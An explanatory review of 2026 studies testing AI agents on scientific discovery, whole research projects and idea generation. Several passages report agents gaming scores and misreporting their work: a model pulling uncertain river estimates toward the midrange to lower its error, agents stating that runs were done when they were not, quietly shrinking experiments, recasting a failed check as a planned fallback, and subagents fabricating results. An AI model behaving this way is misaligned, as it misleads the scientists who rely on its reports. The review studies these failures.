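In EurekaBench's main results, the two leading agents are 1.4 percentage points behind human scientists on predictive accuracy, which is close enough to call a tie. The abstract, however, describes the agents as surpassing the scientists on this measure.

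Broken constraints account for a good part of the 34-point gap in combined scores. If the combined score is an average of prediction and insight, whatever the weights, Fable 5.1 would have scored between 42% and 47% had it satisfied every constraint, so the zero rule lowered its score by roughly 13 to 18 points. Almost all of the remaining gap comes from insight.

Predictive accuracy was a poor guide to how well an agent explained the data. In astrophysics, five agents had nearly the same average predictive accuracy, between 67% and 70%, but their insight scores ranged from 34% to 63%. When two agents attempted the same problem and differed on both measures, the better predictor had the lower insight score 40% of the time. If the two abilities were unrelated, this would happen about half the time.

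The agents also overlooked much of what their own mechanisms implied. In a separate analysis, the judges credited only insights that an agent had stated and deliberately tested, and Fable 5.1's insight score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%. About half of its original score therefore came from conclusions that a judge could draw from the mechanism but that the agent hadn't both stated and tested.

### Whether the insight gap is real

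The human reference for each problem is a published result, except for one from an unpublished manuscript. The scientists behind these results therefore had no four-hour limit, which makes the agents' near-tie on prediction more impressive. But the comparison doesn't show how much insight a scientist would reach in four hours.

The questions also favour the human work. EurekaBench's developers and experts in each field chose questions that reflect the directions research had taken, partly in the same papers that supply the human reference. An agent gets no credit for a true and useful discovery that the questions don't cover.

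The use of AI judges, by contrast, probably makes the gap between the AI submissions and the human reference look smaller. Experts who read some of the submissions found several of the automatic marks too generous, since an AI judge can accept a confident conclusion without checking that it follows from the mechanism. On a problem about a planned fusion reactor, a fusion expert preferred Fable 5.1's submission to the others but thought it was closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's. A stricter judge might widen the gap, although it might also give the human reference a lower mark.

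Some of the gap reflects what the agents were trying to do. The developers gave Fable 5.1 extra guidance on two problems, about worm neurons and the fusion reactor. Telling it that a good mechanism should be useful for further research as well as accurate raised the contribution of insight to its combined score by 10 and 8 points, respectively. Giving it the actual questions raised that contribution by 32.5 and 16 points, so it could evidently explain much more when it knew the questions. Researchers don't get the questions in advance, and part of their job is working out which ones a new result can answer.

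A few of the missing points may come from unclear tasks. On two of the worm problems, GPT-6 Astra found that its observations folder was empty and the signals it had to explain were undefined. It asked for clarification on one and reported that it had established no mechanism on either. On one of the same problems, Fable 5.1 picked some plausible neurons and continued. A scientist would have asked a colleague, which the agent had no way to do. But two problems out of 26 could change GPT-6 Astra's insight score by only a few points, so they explain little of the 40-point gap.

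Despite these caveats, the agents' mechanisms clearly explain less than the best existing science, even when they predict about as well. The size of the gap is much less certain. The differences between agents are better evidence that prediction and insight are separate abilities, because all the agents faced the same questions and time limit, and none had helped inspire the questions.

### What the experiment logs add

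Experts also read the logs of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to see where the agents' investigations went wrong. This evidence doesn't depend on the list of insight questions. They found that the agents often treated a good fit as an explanation. In a problem about how worms zigzag towards food, for instance, an agent adjusted the strength of connections between neurons until the response matched the target, then presented the adjusted model as the mechanism.

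A problem about rivers shows how an agent can pursue a score instead of answering the scientific question. Agents had to estimate 15 properties of a river's catchment, such as how much water the soil holds, from records of rainfall, temperature and streamflow. Some properties can't be determined from some records. For example, a record with no snow can't be used to work out how fast snow melts. GPT-6 Astra handled these cases by moving uncertain estimates towards the middle of the allowed range, which in one trial cut its average error from 0.189 to 0.134. This is sensible when the score is the average error, but a midpoint guess contains no information about the river. Both agents did report which properties the records couldn't determine.

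The agents often noticed a weakness without investigating it. On the fusion problem, Fable 5.1 suspected that one effect was an artefact of a minimum value built into the simulator. It could have lowered the minimum to check, but it didn't. GPT-6 Astra saw how the plasma responded to changes in temperature and density, but stopped before checking whether a different type of turbulence would improve the reactor's performance.

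Some experiments were good too. GPT-6 Astra tested whether a simulator of the human brain used later sounds when calculating its response to earlier ones. It made two recordings that were identical for the first 25 seconds and different afterwards. The simulated responses already differed in the first ten seconds, so the simulator was using the later sounds. Without this control, a researcher could have mistaken the effect for a brain anticipating what comes next.

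These reviews make it more believable that the insight gap comes from how agents investigate, not just from the choice of questions. But the experts reviewed only two agents, mainly in neuroscience and plasma physics. They also didn't read scientists' notebooks in the same way, and published papers leave out most of the hunches their authors never followed up.

### Testing explanations without a judge

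Another way to tell an explanation from a good fit is to test predictions far from the data. *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) does this with 80 hidden systems, each a small simulated world with its own equations. An agent chooses experiments within a limited budget and proposes equations, and a program fits the numbers in them. The final test uses starting conditions outside the normal range, new interventions and much longer runs. For most systems, the agent succeeds if its average error on the hardest group of tests is less than a tenth of the system's variation.

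In one system, two populations never interact directly, but they appear to compete because each lives on a hidden resource that the other uses up. An equation for direct competition might fit ordinary data well but could fail when a population starts at an unusual size. One agent's final model of an ecological system like this one fitted the data it had collected 76% more closely than its first attempt did, yet its predictions diverged on a hidden test.

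GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems and Fable 5.1 solved 38. In 268 of the 490 failures across all nine models, the agent had already collected enough data to succeed if it had found the right equations. So gathering evidence was often the easier part, even though the measurements were noisy. But the budgets were set so that a good investigator could run enough experiments, which a biologist in a real laboratory can't count on.

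A correct model of one system also helped agents solve a related one. Agents with a correct model solved the related system in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. The model gave almost no advantage on a control system that lacked the mechanism the other two shared.

An agent can pass these tests without finding the true mechanism. Of the 230 successful models, 224 contained different terms from the real equations, and 25 had the wrong number of hidden variables. Some of these differences are only other ways of writing the same behaviour, but a scientist using the models to count the hidden resources could still get the wrong answer. EurekaBench's questions can reveal such errors, but they rely on a judge.

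*DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a test set in simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, measures both prediction and explanation. The small model gpt-oss-20b had about a tenth of GPT-5.4's prediction error, but only half its explanation score (0.14 against 0.29). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best on both measures, with by far the lowest prediction errors and explanation scores of 0.59 and 0.61, about twice that of the next model. Neither *DiscoverPhysics* nor Unsatz includes a human score, so EurekaBench's published human results remain the main reference for how much scientists can explain on problems this hard.

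## Shadow evaluations and Into the Unknown: carrying out whole research projects

EurekaBench's agents start with a prepared problem and stop once they have a mechanism. A full research project also requires deciding what evidence would settle the question, dropping approaches that fail, and writing a paper that specialists find convincing. Two experiments from 2026 tested agents on all of these tasks. In one, researchers rejected both papers that an agent wrote on questions from their own unpublished work. In the other, nine agents wrote 135 follow-up papers to existing studies, and no paper met every condition set by the scientists who proposed the follow-ups.

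### How a shadow evaluation works

The six-day trials that R&D World covered come from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). In a *shadow evaluation*, an agent gets the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors review its work as they would a conference submission. The agent therefore can't look up the answer, and its reviewers have spent months on the same question.

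Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first, from a team at the UK AI Security Institute, was about language models' personas, or stable patterns of behaviour. For example, engineers can train a model on formal text and subtract its original internal numbers from the new ones to get a direction that makes the model more formal. The agent had to find out whether researchers could use such directions to measure, combine and control a model's traits.

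The second paper, from the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN, a model that predicts a missing column in a table after seeing some completed rows. A hospital might use it to predict which patients will return within a month. If the mix of patients changes, the predictions can get worse without anyone noticing, because the true outcomes arrive later. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly. The alarm also had to use something specific to this kind of model.

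For each project, Claude Opus 4.8 worked in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, with $3,000 of model credit, GPU time and full web access. It could check its remaining time and money and could delegate tasks to subagents (further copies of the model). One subagent reviewed the finished paper using the NeurIPS review form, and the agent could also send drafts to three outside AI review tools. The papers' authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets.

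The research team stepped in three times, to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a clearer rewrite of both papers.

### The grades

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |

In the Personas project, the agent chose five traits to study (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without a good reason. Its results didn't hold when it expanded the list to ten. It trained the model on text full of words associated with each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting such words from a list, so a score could rise without any deeper change in behaviour. David Africa, the author who reviewed the paper, also found the writing so hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent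 had done.

In the TabPFN project, the agent tested a handful of the model's internal signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent then proposed an alarm based on the model's confidence, which Nguyen considered a copy of existing methods. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones.

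The agents did the engineering well. They repaired rented machines that kept crashing and ran experiments that used hundreds of GPU hours. Nine of 11 coauthors surveyed beforehand expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The literature reviews impressed both reviewers, who said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

### Where the projects went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues found five kinds of failure in the agents' logs. One was poor judgement about how much evidence a publishable claim needs. For example, the Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration to compare three methods. After five hours it had some basic positive results from the first method, and it dropped the other two.

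The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism. The AI reviews raised many of the flaws the authors later pointed out, but the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning weak experiments. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a weak reject. Africa observed that the Personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

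Neither agent abandoned its approach and started again. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then spent the rest of the project arguing that no alarm of this kind could work. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure.

Both agents managed their resources badly, leaving more than half of their model credit unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents have little sense of how much they can do in an hour because they learn from text written by people, who work much more slowly.

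Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, and NeurIPS would have rejected them for that without review. One agent never used its credit for the strongest review tool it had.

To check whether OpenClaw was holding the model back, the team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent had the opposite budget problem, as it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It used a dataset that had changed naturally, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But its experiments were again too small, and Kirgis and colleagues judged that it had contributed nothing new. They report no grade from Nguyen for this run.

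### How much weight two rejections can bear

Two projects are too few to show how often an agent would succeed. Before the trials, the surveyed coauthors' median estimate was a 30% chance of a weak accept or better. If that estimate was right, an agent would still fail on both projects about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%). The scores are more informative than the number of rejections, because neither paper reached even a borderline reject.

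The graders were not neutral. They knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper," a comment he said he would leave out of a real review. The graders are also coauthors of the evaluation, and some of its core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively.

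These biases may have lowered the grades, but they probably don't explain the rejections. The AI reviewers, which had no competing paper, found many of the same faults, and in their final reports the agents themselves rated both papers below the standard for acceptance.

The grades don't show how the agents compare with people, because nobody else tried to answer either question in six days. More time alone probably wouldn't have made the agents succeed, since they stopped exploring early and left money unspent.

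Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. These three models and two newer ones have already attempted a different set of research projects.

### Into the Unknown

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, propose follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 proposed directions cover fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and the scientists knew of no published work on them. Some call for a better method. About half are exploratory, and one of these is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its results become useless.

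An agent receives the original paper with its code and data, the direction, and the full list of conditions its work must meet. It has no time limit, and on six of the projects it has eight H200 GPUs. If it stops, the scaffold can relaunch it up to five times to check and improve its work. It submits a paper along with the code and logs behind it.

Claude Opus 5 drafted the conditions from the scientists' descriptions, and the scientists then made 112 edits. The conditions fall into three groups:

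- *Integrity*: the paper's claims must match the code and logs.
- *Completeness*: the submission must contain everything the task requires, such as a plan written before the main experiments.
- *Sufficiency*: the work must meet the scientist's standard for a successful follow-up.

A submission is valid only if it meets every criterion in all three groups. GPT-6 Astra marks each submission four times, and a criterion counts as met if it passes in at least three of the four markings.

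### One direction and its rubric

One research direction comes from a scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, whose earlier paper introduced two rules, SMART and gSMART, for choosing where an X-ray instrument should measure next. A good rule needs few measurements to map how a material behaves. The agent has to invent a better rule and test it on five mathematical functions whose true shapes are known.

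The rubric includes the following criteria:

1. The agent must run real versions of SMART and gSMART for comparison and disclose any parts of the supplied software that it rewrote.
2. It must use the same procedure to set the new rule's parameters on every function, and label any version that it tuned by hand.
3. It must report three measures of accuracy and uncertainty for every rule.
4. The new rule must need at most half as many measurements as the old ones on at least four of the five functions. The improvement must also be clearly larger than the random variation between runs.

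Suppose each rule may take 200 measurements on one function, and SMART ends with an error of 0.10 and gSMART with 0.08. To meet the fourth criterion on that function, the new rule would have to reach an error of 0.08 within 100 measurements. A rule that was twice as fast on three functions would fail the criterion, because only the highest rating counts as a pass.

Claude Opus 4.8 ran four methods (its new rule, SMART, gSMART and random selection) ten times each on all five functions. It sensibly ran a fifth method, a regular grid, only once per function because the grid gives the same result every time, but it wrote in its log that every method had ten runs. On one function, its analysis program marked the new rule as worse than the existing ones, and the agent kept the rule anyway. It reported that it hadn't doubled the speed on even two functions, called the result a modest advance and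 stopped, although it had no deadline.

This submission failed all three groups of conditions. The false statement about the grid did little harm, but the new rule fell far short of what the scientist wanted.

### Results

| Agent | Submissions passing integrity (of 15) | Integrity criteria met | Other criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
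| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% |

The other three agents, all open-weight models, also failed on integrity every time and met 44% to 53% of the other criteria. In all, 114 submissions failed on integrity. Only one of the 135, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete, and none met the scientist's full standard.

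The marking rule makes a total of zero much less surprising. If a direction had 30 independent criteria and an agent met each one 84% of the time, it would meet all 30 only about once in 200 attempts. Required files or records were missing or inadequate in 128 submissions, and a paper can fail for this reason even if its science is good. The agents knew about these requirements, so such failures still count against them but are only weak evidence about the quality of the research.

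A looser threshold, 90% of the sufficiency criteria, better shows how close the agents came. GPT-6 Astra reached it on four of its 15 projects, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each reached it on three. Nobody has attempted any of these projects by hand, so how a scientist would score under the same rules is unknown.

Models are also improving quickly. Claude Opus 5 met 59.5% of integrity criteria and 66.8% of other criteria, while Opus 5.5 met 90.4% and 80.0%. Working longer, however, doesn't seem to help. GPT-5.6 Sol's median run took 2.9 hours and DeepSeek V4 Pro's took 19.5, but no agent's longer runs were reliably better than its shorter ones.

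### Unsupported claims in agents' papers

The most common integrity failure was a mismatch between the paper and its code or procedure, found in 90 submissions. Reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and 68 claimed work the agent hadn't done. Only two presented numbers typed into the code as if they were computed results.

Many of these errors seem to come from careless checking. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings, but its program for launching the experiments left out one setting. Fable 5 then wrote a second program to check for missing runs, but based it on the launcher's incomplete list. The second program reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. Lee and colleagues audited 64 submissions and found that in 58 of them, agents had checked their own work too leniently. None of the audited submissions came from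 GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

Some agents quietly made the task easier. GLM-5.3 estimated that a set of image experiments with 64 filters would take 30 hours, so it used 16 filters and treated the smaller experiment as if it met the requirement. Kimi K3 had to show that a reduced plasma simulation matched a published result to within 0.35, but the simulation was off by 0.85. Its plan called for one adjustment and another check, but it compared only the general trends instead and described this as a fallback it had planned in advance.

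Claude Opus 4.8 failed on integrity in all 15 of its submissions here, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in the shadow evaluation's two projects. They had looked for attempts to hide or misrepresent results to make a paper more convincing, whereas Lee and colleagues also counted honest mistakes and undisclosed changes. Subagents in the shadow evaluation made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught every case.

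Careless errors and deliberate deception can both mislead a scientist who relies on the finished paper, so work delegated to an agent takes more effort to check. The distinction still matters for fixing the problem, because better checks can catch careless errors more easily than deception.

### Whether the marks are reliable

Lee and colleagues asked the original scientists to read three anonymous submissions each, written by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The scientists made 41 points about whether the papers had achieved the goal, and the automatic marking agreed with all of them. This is good evidence that the marking detects the faults that matter to scientists, but weaker evidence that it doesn't also fail papers for things they would forgive.

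The judge was less reliable on broader questions of scientific quality, where it agreed with 64% of the scientists' points that the rubric covered. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without showing how that work motivated the new method, but the judge had rated the same discussion as substantive. A paper could therefore meet every criterion and still disappoint the scientist who asked for it.

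GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the highest-scoring agent. It may favour papers written in its own style, and the scientists' check didn't include any of its papers, so its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is uncertain. This possible bias doesn't change the main result, since GPT-6 Astra failed its own papers too.

*ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gives partial credit and still finds a large gap between agents and published research. Its 40 tasks span ten scientific fields, and each comes from a published paper that the agent can't see. In one task, the agent receives estimates of the masses and spins of two black holes and must work out which hypothetical light particles they rule out. A score of 50 means the work is as good as the hidden paper. The best agent, Claude Code, averaged 21.5. Taking the highest score by any agent on each task raises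 the average only to 24.6.

As in EurekaBench, the human reference is a published result and the marking criteria are based on it, so an agent can lose marks for reaching a good answer in a different way. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest in the benchmark's simple scaffold, and newer models may do better.

### AI-written papers and peer review

Human reviewers have accepted a few AI-written papers without knowing who wrote them, and Kirgis and colleagues describe two cases. The developers of AI Scientist-v2 submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. ACL 2025, a conference on language processing, accepted a paper by a system called Zochi into its main proceedings, although people had helped prepare the manuscript and respond to reviewers.

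Blind review removes the graders' main bias in a shadow evaluation, but its decisions are noisy. NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again.

One acceptance is also weak evidence of how reliably a system produces good papers, because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. AI Scientist-v2's result is more informative because its developers reported all three attempts, but workshops usually have lower acceptance standards than the main conference.

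The most impressive recent results come from Google's *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). The system starts from a problem addressed in a published machine-learning paper and tries to beat the paper's method:

1. It lists the method's limitations and generates ideas for overcoming them.
2. It tests the most novel ideas on part of the benchmark, drops the bad ones and runs the promising ones in full.
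3. It uses the successes and failures to propose better ideas, while also trying untested ones from the original list.
4. It removes parts of the best new method to see which of them matter.
5. It writes a paper, has an AI reviewer criticise it, runs more experiments in response and revises the paper.

ScientistTwo beat the published method on 86 of 107 problems. The median improvement was 7.7%, and a few large gains raised the average to 25.2%. In one project, the published method scored 0.705 on a test of how well a method makes a model forget chosen information while keeping its other abilities. ScientistTwo's first method scored 0.897. Its final AI reviewer still rated the work inadequate, and a revised method scored 0.916.

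One of the two models behind ScientistTwo was Claude Opus 4.8, which also wrote the rejected papers in the shadow evaluation. ScientistTwo's better results are probably due in large part to its scaffold, which makes it try several ideas and return to unused ones. It can also stop without writing a paper if nothing works. But its problems also come with a benchmark it can use to guide its work, which neither the Personas nor the TabPFN agent had.

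The evidence about the papers' quality is weaker. Nam and colleagues say that AI reviewers rated ScientistTwo's papers above human ones on average. Across all the papers, only ScholarPeer did so, and ScientistTwo had used that reviewer to improve its drafts. The other reviewer, Stanford Agentic Reviewer, gave the 107 human papers an average of about 5.8 and ScientistTwo's papers 5.7. It would have accepted 88% of the human papers and 72% of ScientistTwo's. It had also recommended accepting early drafts in the shadow evaluation, so its approval doesn't mean that specialists would agree.

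ScientistTwo's experimental results are better supported. In an automated audit of 49 of its finished projects, rerunning the code reproduced the reported scores every time. An earlier version of the system had described its method inaccurately in 11 of 50 papers and included 19 references that didn't exist. After Nam and colleagues added agents to find and correct such errors, the audit found none. The corrections targeted the same faults that the audit checks for, so other errors may remain. Still, a similar step could probably have prevented many of the integrity failures in Into the Unknown.

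## Research ideas: novelty before and after they are tried

ScientistTwo could test its ideas on a benchmark and keep the ones that worked. Researchers often have to choose from written descriptions, because a single idea may take months to try. Two linked experiments at Stanford compared ideas from people and from a language model, first as descriptions and then as finished projects. Experts rated the model's ideas as more novel from the descriptions, but that advantage disappeared once people had carried out the ideas.

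### Rating the ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 49 researchers who study language models and related systems, and gave each of them ten days to write one idea. They spent 5.5 hours on average. Each received $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best ideas. The ideas had to be about *prompting*, which means changing a model's instructions to get better results, and the researchers chose from seven topics, such as coding, mathematics and bias.

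The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in mid-2024. Working within a scaffold, it searched for related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, discarded near-duplicates and compared the rest in pairs to find the best. For a separate group of AI ideas, a member of the research team made the final selection instead.

To hide where the ideas came from, the team gave people and the model the same instructions and template, and matched the ideas by topic. A model then rewrote every proposal in one style, and a team member checked that the content of the human proposals hadn't changed. In a small test, experts tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones and were right half the time, no better than guessing.

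The team then randomly assigned the proposals to 79 expert reviewers, within each reviewer's preferred topics. The reviewers wrote 298 reviews and scored each idea out of ten.

| | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas selected by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
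| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas scored higher on novelty than the human ideas, and the difference was statistically significant in all three of the team's tests. They scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference was not significant in all three tests, so it may be due to chance.

The human writers did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their idea in the top 43% of those they had worked on. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas. The other half agreed with 56% of those choices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The same calculation gives 72% for finished papers submitted to the ICLR 2024 conference.

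### Carrying them out

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers turned these ideas into projects. Each named some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing whether a person or Claude had written it. Nineteen worked on human ideas and 24 on AI ideas. They had three months and could change details such as the dataset, but not the core method. They spent an average of 103 hours and submitted their code with a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, gave each project four or five reviews.

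| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell by one to two points on all four measures, significantly more than scores for the human ideas, and the AI ideas lost their lead. The human ideas finished slightly ahead on every measure, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance.

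Poorer work on the AI ideas probably doesn't explain the fall. Reviewers rated the two groups' projects about equally faithful to the original proposals and gave their code the same average score. But the people with AI ideas spent 19 fewer hours on average, which may have lowered their projects' scores a little.

Luck in the first round explains some of the AI ideas' larger fall. The 24 AI ideas had higher first-round scores than AI ideas in general, and the 19 human ideas had slightly lower effectiveness scores than human ideas in general. Because the reviewers were so inconsistent, a second set of scores would tend to move both groups back towards their averages. A full return to those averages would have made the AI ideas' effectiveness scores fall by about 0.8 points more than the human ones, but they fell by 1.8 points more.

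Some AI proposals also included experiments that were impractical or impossible. One relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. Six called for people, often many of them, to judge the results, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. For one of these six, the plan to have native speakers rate a model's answers was a main reason the first reviewers had found the idea exciting. But leaving out all six proposals hardly changes the study's results.

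A bigger reason is that reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether the method will work. One wrote that a proposal would deserve acceptance at any conference if its experiments succeeded, but that there might be no paper if they didn't. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that the proposal reviewers had mostly overlooked.

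### One idea before and after

One of Claude's ideas, Differential Confidence Mapping, was meant to correct how confident a language model says it is. If a model says it is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, about 80 of them should be right. The researcher who carried out the idea built it as follows:

1. Take a question and write several variants of it, some harder and some from a slightly different subject.
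2. Ask the model how confident it is in its answer to each one, and which of two questions it is more confident about.
3. Link the questions in a network that records these comparisons.
4. When a new question arrives, find similar questions in the network and use their positions to adjust the model's stated confidence.

The proposal scored 6.0 for novelty, 5.0 for expected effectiveness and 5.3 overall. In the experiments, the method's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.6 percentage points at its best setting. A standard correction that only rescales the model's stated confidence had a gap of 0.4 points and needed no network. The new method was better at choosing which questions the model should decline to answer, but the reviewers still gave the finished project 6.3 for novelty, 2.3 for effectiveness and 2.3 overall.

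The idea was still novel after someone tried it, but no longer attractive, because a much simpler method did the main job better. Such a steep fall was unusual. Another of Claude's ideas, for keeping long answers relevant and concise, scored 5.0 overall as a finished project, and one of the human ideas scored only 3.0.

An idea's overall score before it was tried was a poor guide to its score afterward, for human ideas as well as AI ideas. The correlation between the two scores was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, where 1 would be a perfect correlation and 0 none. The samples are small, but these figures are a reason to be cautious about any test that judges only proposals, including SnyderBench.

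### How wide a range agents explore

A scientist who asks an agent for hundreds of ideas also needs them to differ from one another. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas Claude wrote for each topic were distinct.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared the range of AI ideas with that of human papers on a much larger scale. They collected 219,655 ideas from five models in five scaffolds, across 155 research areas from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. Each run started from five related papers, and in four of the scaffolds the agent could search for more.

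To measure range, they used a program that turns each text into a *vector*, a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space. Texts with similar meanings get similar directions. If θ is the angle between two vectors, the distance between the texts is:

*d* = 1 − cos θ

The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. The *breadth* of a set of ideas is the average distance over all pairs. For example, three ideas with pairwise distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 have a breadth of 0.5.

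Within a research area, the AI ideas had an average breadth of 0.554, 7.5% below the 0.599 for human papers. The AI ideas also stayed closer to their starting papers, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the same starting papers. Only 10.5% of the AI ideas asked a question that the starting papers hadn't, although 90.4% introduced a new method.

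The gap in distance from the starting papers is the larger of the two, but it comes from a less fair comparison. A human paper may cite another in passing and be about something else, whereas an agent given five papers to start from will naturally stay near them.

The scaffold and prompt also make a large difference. A single plain request for a novel idea produced ideas at an average distance of 0.265 from the starting papers. In Agent Laboratory, where several copies of a model discuss a proposal and the prompt asks for something "unlike anything seen before", the average was 0.382, not far below the human figure. Using several models widens the range of ideas. Ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average, which closes about a third of the gap with human papers. A laboratory that relies on one model and one prompt will therefore get a narrower range of ideas than it could.

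Distance between texts is also a poor measure of value. A nonsensical idea can be far from all the others, and an important experiment may differ from an earlier one by only a few words. Tang and Yang estimated each AI idea's potential impact from the citations of the 20 most similar human papers, and got 0.387, compared with 0.492 for later human papers. But the human figure comes from those papers' own citations, so the two aren't directly comparable. When they tested whether similar papers could predict a real paper's citations, the correlation was only 0.155. The lower AI score is therefore weak evidence that the AI ideas were less valuable.

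People also cluster around similar ideas. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas derived from their own recent papers. They favoured ideas similar to their own and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. Agents that learned to please such reviewers would probably become more conventional. But none of the models proposed without prompting that an effect might not exist, which people do more readily.

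### The community of 936 agents

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 study by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, measured novelty in finished work. It describes 936 agents that spent 12 weeks writing papers, reviewing one another and talking in chat rooms they had set up themselves. According to Maier (*A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, 2026), the agents belonged to 35 real laboratories, whose staff provided the hardware, budgets and research topics but weren't supposed to write code or edit papers.

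The researchers measured novelty in two ways. In one comparison, two Gemini models that were not shown the authors' names rated 202 of the agents' papers and 202 matched human preprints (papers released before peer review) from the same months. On a ten-point scale, the agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour but 0.39 points lower for novelty.

The other comparison covered *continual learning*, which is training a model on new material without making it worse at what it learned earlier. Of 166 human papers accepted at leading conferences, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a measure or a phenomenon, compared with 20% of the agents' 125 studies. In most of their other studies, the agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and proposed no solution.

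The true gap in novelty probably lies between these two results. The comparison of 90% with 20% exaggerates it, because leading conferences select papers partly for novelty and the 125 agent studies were not selected that way. The Gemini ratings may understate it. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews put too little emphasis on novelty compared with expert reviews. Ahmad and colleagues also found that all 21 text-only AI judges they checked failed a simple test with scrambled text, which is a reason to distrust both the novelty and the rigour scores.

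Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's. But the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The agents were good at checking numbers against code, but 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect treated this as proof that no effect existed.

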